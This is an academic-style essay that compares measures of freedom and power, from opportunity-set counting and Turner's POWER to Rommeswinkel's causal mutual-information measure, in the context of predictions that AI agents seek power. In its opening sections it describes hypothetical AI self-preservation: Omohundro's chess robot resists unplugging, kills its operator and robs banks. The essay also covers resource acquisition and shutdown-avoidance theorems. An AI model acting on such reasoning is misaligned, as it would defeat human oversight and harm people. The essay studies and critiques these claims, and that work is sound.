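# Causal and opportunity-set measures of freedom and power for AI agents

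## Options, influence and the prediction that AI agents seek power

Measures of freedom and power use a number or a ranking to express how much an agent can do. Economists and voting theorists have built several for people. Some rank sets of options by how much choice they offer, and others calculate how often a single vote decides a ballot. Basteck and Lojkine (2025) observe in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* that these two lines of work have had little to do with each other. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) took up the subject for a different reason. They want to predict how a capable AI agent would behave when nobody knows its ultimate goals. An AI agent here means a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts on them. Their best-known prediction is that such an agent would seek power.

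### One means for many goals

AI agents are predicted to seek power because an agent can usually get more of whatever it wants if it has more money, more computing power and more time before somebody switches it off. Agents whose final goals (the things they want for their own sake) have nothing in common should therefore pursue some of the same means. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

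In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show several "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, worked through the argument using a chess robot. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how well each possible result serves that goal, weighted by the result's probability. An unplugged robot wins no games, so being unplugged has very low utility and preventing it becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist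 becomes a subgoal too, because a utility function that counts only chess games gives murder no negative weight. More processors would help the robot search for moves, and more money would buy chess books and tutors. According to Omohundro, these benefits are enough to motivate the robot to break into computers and rob banks.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined the claim that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same means with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about an AI's goals from its intelligence, and convergent means become one of the few ways to predict its behaviour. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Even a very limited goal can give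 an agent a reason to acquire resources. An agent that wanted thirty-two paperclips and has made them can still put effort into checking the count repeatedly, as long as doing so sacrifices nothing it cares about.

Bostrom made his strongest claims about a "singleton", a superintelligence with no significant rivals. He wrote that where other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understood, and that competitors may already have taken everything within a latecomer's reach.

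The prediction that AI agents seek power allows for exceptions. GreaterWrong's wiki article *Instrumental convergence* presents convergence as a claim about the default case. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common as products, but the best way to carry energy to the factory is probably much the same for both. The article also warns that a strategy can be better than doing nothing for most goals and still be a poor choice for all of them. For example, a 20,000-dollar plane ticket gets a traveller to San Francisco, but a 400-dollar ticket does too.

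### Why the argument needs a measure

Power is on neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that both writers make little explicit use of the concept, though most of the entries on their lists fit under it. An agent that survives has at least some power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and better cognition increase that power. Later writers treat power as central. Joseph Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, calls it extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition".

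In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow identifies a problem with defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost. More power in this sense is useful to every agent, but only in the way that cost-free birthday candles are, and nobody concludes from their usefulness that superintelligent machines will use birthday candles. What counts as power also depends on an agent's ends, so an observer who does not know what an AI wants cannot say what its power would look like, or whether its gain would have to be humanity's loss.

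If power instead means having more options, the claim is no longer true by definition and might be false. More options take longer to consider, and an agent with more options than everyone else may attract resentment and competition. The argument therefore needs a definition of power that does not guarantee the claim, but still lets someone compare two situations without knowing the agent's goals.

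Even under a good definition of power, power could be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources first. Thorstad (2024) makes the same distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and objects that several theorems about power-seeking establish only that agents keep their options open or avoid shutdown, which he does not count as seeking power.

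Whether he is right to keep the two apart depends on what power is, and there are two main accounts of it. On the more familiar account, an agent has more power the more outcomes it can reach, or the more goals it could achieve from its current position. On the other, an agent has more power the more its choices make a difference, in the sense that things would have turned out otherwise had it acted otherwise. The two accounts nearly agree about a castaway alone on an island, since whatever he can reach he reaches by choosing it. They diverge when other people's choices also affect the outcome. Any minister in a cabinet of twenty can truthfully say that her vote might be the one that carries a policy, yet her vote may hardly ever change the result.

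Neither candidate is a measure of how well an agent's life goes. Basteck and Lojkine mention the slave of a benevolent master, who may live well but decide nothing, and the citizen who has no vote but whose preferences happen to match the majority's.

### The vocabulary

An *opportunity set* is the set of outcomes from which an agent can choose. For example, a diner whose menu offers soup, fish and pie has the opportunity set {soup, fish, pie}. Often, though, an agent can choose only how likely each outcome is. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If the kitchen runs out of fish one evening in ten and serves pie instead, a diner who orders fish chooses the lottery that gives fish with probability 0.9 and pie with probability 0.1. Tarsney uses opportunity sets made up of lotteries. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events. Each complete plan for the tree yields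 one lottery over final outcomes, so choosing a plan amounts to choosing a lottery from the set.

A *game form* is the set of rules that determines the outcome from several agents' actions, without specifying anyone's preferences. For example, two diners might share one dish. Each writes down a dish, and the kitchen cooks it if they agree and sends soup if they do not. A *strategy profile* lists how every agent behaves, such as the first diner writing "fish" while the second tosses a coin between fish and pie.

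The first diner's opportunity set depends on what her companion writes. If he writes "fish", she can have fish or soup. If he writes "pie", she can have pie or soup, and if he writes "soup", she gets soup whatever she does. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1994 that opportunity-set measures have this difficulty when agents interact, and Rommeswinkel (2021) sets out to solve it in *Measuring Freedom in Games*.

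Basteck and Lojkine avoid this problem differently, by using the *menu*, the set of outcomes that one agent can bring about while the others' behaviour stays fixed. The first diner therefore has one menu for each thing her companion might write. In a yes/no vote, a voter's menu is {Yes, No} when the other votes leave the result open and contains a single outcome otherwise.

Basteck and Lojkine define an agent's *relevant outcomes* as outcomes described only by the features that matter to that agent. If the diners order separate drinks and she does not care what he drinks, two evenings that differ only in his drink are the same relevant outcome for her. They call an agent's influence on its own relevant outcomes its freedom, and its influence on other agents' relevant outcomes its *power over others*.

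Much of the mathematics on AI power-seeking comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The standard setting there is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, and in each state the agent takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and that action. The agent tries to make the discounted sum

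$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A cleaning robot that goes through one door a minute, and earns a point for every minute it spends in the kitchen, faces a Markov decision process. There is only one decision-maker in this setting. If other people live in the house, their behaviour has to go into the probabilities along with the draughts and the slippery floor.

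Two more terms come from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has none. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from observing another:

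$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$. It falls to zero when the variables are independent, as *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) explains. If a friend watches a fair toss and reports it truthfully, her report and the coin share one bit; if she reports without looking, they share nothing.

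Mutual information alone does not establish influence. A barometer reading shares information with tomorrow's storm but does not cause it. Using mutual information to measure control therefore means ruling out such non-causal links, which Rommeswinkel does by requiring that the players' strategies be uncorrelated with one another and with chance moves.

### Two switches and a lamp

A very small example is enough to contrast the measures. A person and an AI each set a switch to 0 or 1, with $h$ denoting the person's setting and $a$ the AI's. One of three wiring rules then determines the person's outcome $x$, which could be whether a lamp in the person's room is lit ($x = 1$) or unlit ($x = 0$).

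In the direct wiring, $x = h$, so the AI's switch does nothing. In the veto wiring, $x = h \text{ AND } a$, so the lamp lights only when both switches are at 1, and the AI can keep the room dark. In the exclusive-or wiring, $x = h \text{ XOR } a$, so the lamp lights when the two settings differ, like a staircase light with a switch on each floor.

| Person's switch $h$ | AI's switch $a$ | Direct | Veto | Exclusive-or |
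|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each wiring is a game form. A strategy profile then specifies how the AI and the person behave. The standard assumption is that the AI's switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 and that the person does not see it before choosing. Since the lamp is the person's relevant outcome, any influence the AI has on it is power over others.

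The person seems freest with direct wiring, because nobody else can affect the lamp. The other two wirings are harder to rank. With exclusive-or, the person's switch always changes the lamp, whatever the AI has done, but the person cannot tell which position will light it. With the veto, the person's switch does nothing whenever the AI's is at 0. But a person who wants darkness can always have it, and one who wants light at least knows which position to choose.

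Four positions differ over what ought to count in a case like this, and over how much any such count can predict:

- Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures power by reach, as the value an agent could attain from a given state on average over many possible goals, and argues that most goals favour keeping options open.
- Rommeswinkel measures freedom by causal control, as the mutual information between a player's strategies and that player's own outcomes.
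- Basteck and Lojkine keep sets of options as the measure, but take each agent's menu at a given behaviour of the others and separate its freedom from its power over others.
- Tarsney accepts that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but argues that no such notion of power can rank all of an agent's possible options without information about its final goals, so that convergence predicts most for agents with a good shot at absolute or near-absolute power.

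## Measuring power by what an agent can reach

Two people can end up with the same outcome even though one had far more options. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate who would most like to be a civil engineer. In one society engineering is the only occupation open to her, and in another she picks it from a broad range of attractive occupations. She becomes an engineer in both, so an economist who looks only at her job will see no difference. A measure based on opportunity sets also counts the occupations she turned down.

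Such measures need very little information, and that is the best argument for them. Suppose that set $A$ contains everything in set $B$. Then for every utility function $u$,

$$\max_{x \in A} u(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in B} u(x),$$

because the best option in $B$ is also available in $A$. An agent that moves from $B$ to $A$ can do at least as well as before, whatever it wants, provided that looking through the extra options costs it nothing. Nobody has to know its goals or predict its behaviour to reach this conclusion. For an observer who knows nothing about what an AI wants, that is a firm place to start, and it is also the core of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

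Inclusion leaves most pairs of sets unranked. A diner with {soup, fish} has at least as much choice as a diner with {soup}, but inclusion doesn't rank either of them against a diner with {pie}. Similarly, an AI that controls a bank account and an AI that controls a data centre can each do things the other can't, so comparing them requires a further principle.

### Counting options

The simplest further principle is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three axioms, each of which sounds reasonable by itself:

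- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom. A diner who can have only soup is exactly as free as one who can have only fish.
- Strict monotonicity: two options offer strictly more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: if somebody adds the same new option to two sets, or removes an option that both contain, the ranking of the two sets stays as it was.

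Together with transitivity (if $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ offers at least as much as $C$), these axioms leave only one possible ranking. Soup alone and fish alone offer equal freedom, so {soup, pie} and {fish, pie} do too, because we have added pie to both. Pie alone and stew alone also offer equal freedom, and adding fish to both shows that {fish, pie} and {fish, stew} do too. By transitivity, {soup, pie} offers the same freedom as {fish, stew}, though the two menus have no dish in common. Repeating these swaps one dish at a time shows that any two menus of the same length offer the same freedom.

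Strict monotonicity makes it possible to rank menus of different lengths. {soup, pie} offers more than {soup}, so by independence {soup, fish, pie} offers more than {soup, fish}, and an extra dish always improves a menu. A menu of five dishes therefore ranks above a menu of three others, because any three of the five rank equal to the shorter menu and the full five rank above those three. Pattanaik and Xu called the result "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

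Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one leads to ranking sets by counting their options. If an extra option is only required not to reduce freedom, two rankings remain, counting and a useless ranking on which all sets are equally free. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, the remaining rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. With a limit of three, a fourth dish adds no freedom. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, so Foster attributes the result to the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom.

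That axiom removes every difference between options before the counting starts, though it seems modest because a person with one option has no choice to make. Under it, a prisoner who can only stay in his cell and a traveller who can only take the train to the coast are equally free, and independence then extends this equality to larger sets. Foster writes of the "profound arbitrariness" of counting.

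### Near-duplicates, diversity and possible preferences

The standard objection to counting options is that a near-duplicate counts as a full option. Suppose a kitchen offers soup and pie and can add one more dish, either fish or a second pie from the same batch. Either addition raises the count by one, but most diners would say that the second pie, unlike the fish, gives them almost no new choice.

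Anyone who agrees with those diners must reject independence as well as strict monotonicity. A menu with only soup and a menu with only one pie offer equal freedom. If the second pie is added to both menus, one diner can choose between soup and pie, while the other can choose between two pies. Independence implies that these diners are equally free. Foster regards the half of independence that concerns additions as unambiguous, but this example seems a good reason to doubt it.

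Some economists reply by giving weight to diversity. They start from a judgement about which options are alike, then either count the groups of similar options or measure how dissimilar the options are. Two pies from one batch form a single group, so the second adds nothing. Rommeswinkel points to work by Gustafsson and by Sher that evaluates the diversity of sets of lotteries in a similar way. But somebody must supply the judgement about which options are alike. If one of the pies contains nuts, the two are nearly the same dish to most diners but very different to a diner with an allergy.

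The example of the allergic diner suggests that how much an option adds should depend on preferences. If Jill has a single known preference, a set of occupations is worth as much as its best member, and the occupations she would never choose are worth nothing. But she may prefer engineering today and suspect that she will prefer teaching when she has to choose. On the ranking that Foster calls effective freedom, $A$ offers at least as much as $B$ if the best option in $A$ is at least as good as the best option in $B$ under every preference she might turn out to have. One very good option may be enough if her possible preferences are all similar, but she needs variety if they differ widely. If she might have any preference at all, the ranking reduces to set inclusion, which leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

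According to Foster, Kenneth Arrow closed the gaps in 1995 by giving each possible preference a probability. If $p_j$ is the probability that Jill will have the utility function $u_j$, the value of the set is

$$\sum_j p_j \,\max_{x \in A} u_j(x),$$

the average, over her possible preferences, of how well she could then do. A second pie raises this figure noticeably only if there is a fair chance of a preference that puts it well ahead of the first. Foster adds that when every ordering of the options is possible and equally likely, Arrow's ranking can turn into the Pattanaik–Xu count. So counting is less naive than it looks. It can be the right thing to do for someone who has no idea which preference will apply and no reason to group the options.

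### Turner's POWER

Arrow's formula describes a person who is unsure of her own future preferences. An observer who is unsure of an AI's goals can use the same mathematics, and Turner's measure, which he calls POWER, has essentially this form. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it for a Markov decision process:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal D}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

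Here $s$ is the agent's current state. $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state and represents one possible goal. $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over such goals, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent could expect to collect from $s$ if its goal were $R$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward for already being in $s$, whatever it does next.

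The fraction in front converts the sum into a reward per step. The weights on future rewards, $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the fraction cancels this total. If the best an agent could do was collect 0.6 at every future step, its POWER would be 0.6 whether $\gamma$ was 0.5 or 0.99. Without the fraction, the sum would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

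The simplest case is a robot in a hall with $n$ doors. Behind each door is a room that it can enter in one step and never leave, and the reward for each room is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The robot will go to the room with the highest reward. For any number $t$ between 0 and 1, the highest of the $n$ rewards is at most $t$ only if all of them are, and the probability of that is $t^n$. The average of the highest reward is therefore

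$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - t^n\right) dt \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} \;=\; \frac{n}{n+1},$$

and this is the POWER of standing in the hall. One door gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and a hundred give about 0.99.

In this special case, POWER ranks halls in the same order as a count of doors, but each extra door raises it by less than the last. Going from one door to two raises POWER by 1/6, while going from a hundred to two hundred raises it by only about 0.005. Even a small drawback could therefore outweigh the gain from the second hundred doors, which a count alone would not show.

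In less simple cases, POWER and counting can also rank situations differently. Suppose the robot steps through a single door and a fair coin decides which of two sealed rooms it lands in. Counting the rooms it might end up in gives two, but its POWER is 1/2, the same as with one room, because it can't choose between them.

Timing matters too. Turner and colleagues work out an example in which an agent can stay in its present state or step into a neighbouring one that sends it straight back. If the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can enjoy it only every other step. With uniform rewards its POWER is

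$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right),$$

or about 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent could settle in either state, its POWER would be 2/3, and if it could never leave its present state, 1/2. So the half-usable option counts for about half, which is more sensible than counting it as one or as zero.

Near-duplicates can also count for less than a full option, depending on $\mathcal D$. Three rooms with independent rewards give 3/4. If two of them always have equal rewards, for example because they contain indistinguishable pies, the result is 2/3, the same as for two rooms. Assuming independent rewards for every state rules out duplicates, so the result then depends on how the observer divides the world into states.

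POWER is a weighted opportunity set. The set contains the courses of behaviour open to the agent, each with its own probabilities and timing, and the weights come from the goals the observer thinks possible. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of states by POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be switched off, being switched off has the highest POWER.

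### Why most goals favour the side with more options

Although POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals, Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to draw general conclusions about having more options. Their only assumption about which goals are likely is that swapping rewards between states should not make a goal count for more or less.

Imagine a robot at a fork. If it goes left it ends up in room A for good. If it goes right it can settle in either room B or room C, whichever it likes. Assume that it cares only about where it ends up, and that the three rooms have the rewards 9, 5 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders:

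| Room A | Room B | Room C | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | Left |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Right |

Four goals favour right and two favour left. The argument for the general case pairs off the goals instead of listing them. If a goal favours left, A has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of A and B produces a partner goal in which B has the highest reward, so the partner favours right. Different goals that favour left have different partners, because repeating the swap brings back the original goal. At least as many goals therefore favour right as left. Right has strictly more because the goals that rank room C highest also favour right, and none of them is the partner of a goal that favours left.

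Turner and colleagues call the collection of all such rearrangements of one goal its orbit. In their theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many goals favor the larger side as favor the smaller one. The pairing works for any three rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1. The argument also applies to probability distributions over goals, and to POWER. If some distribution gives the left side more POWER than the right, swapping the states produces a distribution that gives the right side more.

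This works only if the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, with some states exchanged for others. Having more states on the right is not enough. Suppose the robot can go left to room A or go right, where a coin toss decides which of two rooms it lands in. The right side has two possible destinations, but the robot can't be certain of reaching either one. With independent uniform rewards, left is then best half the time.

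Turner and colleagues admit that an exact copy is often hard to find. They prove a more widely applicable theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, the comparison involves only the states or cycles of states in which it could spend the long run. An agent that is shut down is usually stuck in one state forever, while an agent that stays on can normally settle in many others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

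They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but dropping its usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most ways of assigning rewards to those patterns make it best not to run into the ghost immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's usual score.

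The results describe tendencies and allow exceptions. As *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) notes, no particular optimal policy is guaranteed to seek more choice. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that benefit greatly from a state can raise its POWER even though most goals would be better served elsewhere. An agent that tends not to stay in a given state may also still pass through it, as when a robot stops briefly in the middle of a room.

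Weighting the members of an orbit equally is a further assumption. Designers do not choose reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues accept that some members may be much more likely than others to be the goal a designer specifies. They reply that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a conjecture about design that the theorems do not settle.

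The original theorems also assume that the agent behaves optimally in a finite environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption. A decision procedure is retargetable, roughly, if changing a parameter such as its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. The pairing argument needs only retargetability, and it covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner also shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the 2019 result as one of the most detailed power-seeking theorems, though Thorstad denies that keeping options open amounts to seeking power.

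### When other agents also choose

Suppose that, in the example above, a second robot instead of a coin decides which room the first robot lands in. The first robot's prospects then depend on what the second robot wants and on what it expects the first to do. A Markov decision process can represent the second robot only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

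Economists ran into the same obstacle much earlier, when Pattanaik raised it in 1994. One agent's choice can change the options available to another, whose choice can in turn change the options available to the first. According to Rommeswinkel, this has kept economists from measuring freedom by opportunity sets even in a simple exchange economy, where people only trade goods they already own.

Two traders illustrate the problem. Ann has ten apples and Ben has ten pears. Each proposes a swap, and they trade only if the proposals match. Ann can keep her ten apples whatever Ben does, but she can have six apples and four pears only if he proposes the matching swap. We could include in her opportunity set every basket that some proposal of Ben's would let her have. Her set would then include nine apples and ten pears, because Ben might offer all his pears for one apple. By the same reasoning,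 Ben's set would include ten apples and nine pears. But they cannot both have these baskets, because there are only ten apples.

One well-known exception is a perfectly competitive market. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, observe that such a market has so many buyers and sellers that no single consumer affects prices. Each consumer can then buy any basket of goods she can afford, so her budget set is a true opportunity set. Outside such markets, a person's action may not determine the outcome by itself. An ill-paid worker is free to join a strike, but whether he gets a pay rise or loses his job may depend on how many colleagues join too.

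Pattanaik and Xu reject the idea of avoiding the problem by counting the worker's actions and ignoring outcomes. A person with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has hardly any real freedom. People value a choice of actions because they hope to affect what happens.

Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, considers another solution: describing each option so fully that it includes what everyone else does. Two options could then differ only in what the neighbours do, so saying that someone can choose freely between them would imply that she chooses her neighbours' actions. Bervoets also shows that a person's freedom can change while her own list of actions stays the same. For example, a man walks in the forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but he now risks being shot. Patients, by contrast, gain freedom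 when a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too, even though the patients' own actions stay the same.

A third possibility is to describe each action by the set of outcomes that might follow from it. This description can miss whether the person's choice affects the outcome. In the two-switch example with exclusive-or wiring, the lamp may end up lit or unlit whichever position the person chooses, so both positions have the description {lit, unlit}. If the person's switch is then disconnected and the lamp follows the AI's switch alone, both positions keep that description, even though the person's choice always made a difference before and now never does. Pattanaik and Xu make the same point with a game form of three strategies for each player.

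The set {lit, unlit} is ambiguous because it can list things the person may choose or things that may happen to her. Economists rank sets under both readings, and *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys both, the first as opportunity sets and the second as choice under complete uncertainty. Pattanaik and Xu also consider fixing the other player's action and listing what the first player could then obtain, which is the idea behind menus.

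In the veto wiring, the result of that procedure depends only on how the AI's switch is set. If the AI's switch is at 1, the person can have the lamp lit or unlit. If it is at 0, the lamp stays dark whatever the person does. By the Pattanaik–Xu count, the person has two options in the first case and one in the second. With independent uniform rewards for light and darkness, the average best reward is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

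If the AI also cares about the lamp, it is in the same position, with two options when the person's switch is at 1 and one option when it is at 0. Each agent's opportunity set therefore depends on what the other has chosen. To give a single figure for the person's freedom, an observer must make some prediction about how the AI will behave, although the great advantage of opportunity sets was that they seemed to require no such prediction.

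## Measuring freedom by causal control over outcomes

If measuring a person's freedom among other people always requires a prediction about those people, we might as well include the prediction in what we measure. Rommeswinkel takes this approach. He imagines a policy maker who must choose between institutions without knowing who will hold which position or what those people will want. The policy maker knows the rules of each institution and has beliefs about how people act under them.

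He calls a game form together with such beliefs a *process*. He needs the beliefs to determine how closely people's choices correlate with what happens to them, and the game form to determine whether the choices are the cause. The measure doesn't use anyone's utility function, and the policy maker need not assume that people are rational or that their behaviour forms an equilibrium. An observer who does not know an agent's goals could therefore use the measure, given some record of how such agents behave.

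The two diners who share one dish, and get soup whenever they write down different ones, are a simple example. Suppose the first diner writes "fish" or "pie" with equal probability, and her companion independently does the same. She gets soup half the time, fish a quarter of the time and pie a quarter of the time, so her dish has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Once we know what she wrote, the dish is equally likely to be that or soup, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information between her choice and her dish is the difference, 0.5 bits. If her companion always wrote "fish", she alone would decide between fish and soup, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. Her opportunity set depends on what he writes each time, whereas the mutual information is a single figure for the whole process.

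The beliefs concern strategies, and a strategy may itself involve chance. Suppose half the diners at a restaurant always order soup and the other half always order fish. We can predict a diner's dish from their strategy, so the role of diner has 1 bit of freedom. If every diner instead tosses a coin between soup and fish, the kitchen sends out the same dishes in the same proportions, but the role has zero bits of freedom, because everybody follows the same strategy and knowing it doesn't help us predict the dish. Rommeswinkel admits that we cannot tell these two cases apart from a record of past orders and would need experiments.

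### Separating influence from coincidence

His main example is the bus service in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law no passenger had to give up a seat to another, but drivers often made black passengers stand so that white passengers could sit. The simplified game has two roles, a passenger and a driver. The passenger either walks to work or waits for the bus. If the driver passes her by, she either walks and arrives late or cancels the trip. If he lets her on, she will at some point be told to give up her seat. She can yield and stand for the rest of the ride, or refuse. If she refuses, the driver either respects the law, and she stays seated, or calls the police, and she goes to jail and loses her job.

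Suppose a passenger walks on exactly the days when the driver would have called the police, and rides and keeps her seat on all other days. Her behaviour and the driver's each perfectly predict whether she walks or sits, so each of them seems to have complete control over that outcome.

The correlation has at least two possible explanations. Hot weather may put the driver in a foul mood and also make the passenger prefer to walk. Or she may be responding to the driver himself, by checking who is driving and waiting for another day if he has a bad reputation. A policy maker may well judge the two cases differently, even though the correlation is the same in both.

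Rommeswinkel therefore requires beliefs about different players, and about chance, to be independent. Anything that links the players' behaviour must be included in the game form. The weather becomes a chance move, and what the passenger knows about the driver becomes part of her plan ("board if he is fair, otherwise walk"). Any remaining correlation between a player's strategy and that player's outcome is then due to the strategy's causal effect.

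### Six conditions on the policy maker's ranking

To isolate the value of choosing, he uses an operation called *choice removal*, which replaces a player's choice between some strategies with a random draw that has the same probabilities. In the restaurant, a lottery would assign soup to half the diners and fish to the other half. The kitchen would cook the same dishes, and people at other tables would notice no difference. If the policy maker still prefers the original arrangement, the reason can only be that the diners chose for themselves.

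He then asks what a reasonable ranking of processes would look like, and proposes six axioms:

- Rationality: the policy maker can compare any two processes, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Continuity: under fixed rules, a small enough change in beliefs about behaviour never reverses a strict preference.
- Outcome Equivalence: two processes rank equally if we can match up each player's strategies so that the matched ones are equally likely and give that player the same chances of each relevant outcome.
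- Lottery Independence: where chance decides everything, mixing two processes with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged.
- Strategy Independence: the value of letting a player, and not chance, choose between certain strategies does not depend on the player's other choices.
- Subprocess Monotonicity: improving one part of a process improves the whole, provided that the outcomes in that part cannot occur anywhere else in it.

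One of his examples illustrates Strategy Independence. A policy maker who learns that genes determine who dislikes bitter vegetables might judge people to be slightly less free. The axiom requires this loss of freedom to be the same whether or not genes also determine who smokes.

The proviso in Subprocess Monotonicity prevents a choice between identical options from being ranked as highly as a real choice. Suppose a passenger can sit or stand, and a policy maker thinks a bus with only seats is exactly as good as a bus with only standing room. Without the proviso, we could replace the "sit" branch with a second "stand" branch without making the process worse. The policy maker would then have to rank a bus where the passenger can only stand as highly as one where the passenger can do either.

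Lottery Independence applies only where no player has any influence. If it covered all processes, the policy maker could never prefer uncertainty that comes from people's choices to the same uncertainty produced by a lottery, and so could not value freedom at all. The axiom still excludes some views that people might hold, such as objecting to lotteries that depend on gender while accepting lotteries that depend on race.

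The Outcome Equivalence axiom implies that adding an action to the game form doesn't change the measure unless somebody takes that action with positive probability. This is convenient because nobody could list everything a passenger in Montgomery might have done, which includes building her own vehicle. But the Pattanaik–Xu count is based on the opposite idea, that a second option always adds freedom, whether or not anyone wants it. Anyone who values having an option that she will certainly never use should reject this axiom, and therefore the measure.

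### From the conditions to mutual information

Rommeswinkel proves that a ranking satisfies the six axioms exactly when it orders processes by a sum with one term for each player (he also assumes that each player has enough outcomes that matter to the ranking). The term for player $i$ is

$$U_i \;=\; \sum_{s}\theta_i(s)\sum_{x} p(x\mid s)\left(v_i(x) + d_i \,\ln\frac{p(x\mid s)}{p(x)}\right).$$

Here $\theta_i(s)$ is the probability that the player follows strategy $s$, $x$ runs over the player's relevant outcomes, $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of $x$ given $s$, and $p(x)$ is its overall probability. The number $v_i(x)$ is what the policy maker thinks outcome $x$ is worth to someone in the player's role. It is not the player's own utility, which the policy maker doesn't know.

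The logarithm compares how likely an outcome is under the player's strategy with how likely it is overall. If the strategy makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. In the shared-dish example, a diner who writes "fish" and gets it has raised the probability of fish from 1/4 to 1/2, a doubling, which is worth one bit. When she gets soup instead, her choice has not changed its probability, and the contribution is zero. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is again 0.5 bits. Averaged over strategies and outcomes in this way, the logarithm is the mutual information between the two. (The natural logarithm in the formula only changes the unit.)

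Choice removal also gives this quantity. If chance determines all of a player's choices instead, every outcome remains as likely as before, so the part of $U_i$ that comes from $v_i$ stays the same. $U_i$ loses only $d_i$ times the mutual information, and he defines the player's freedom value as this loss.

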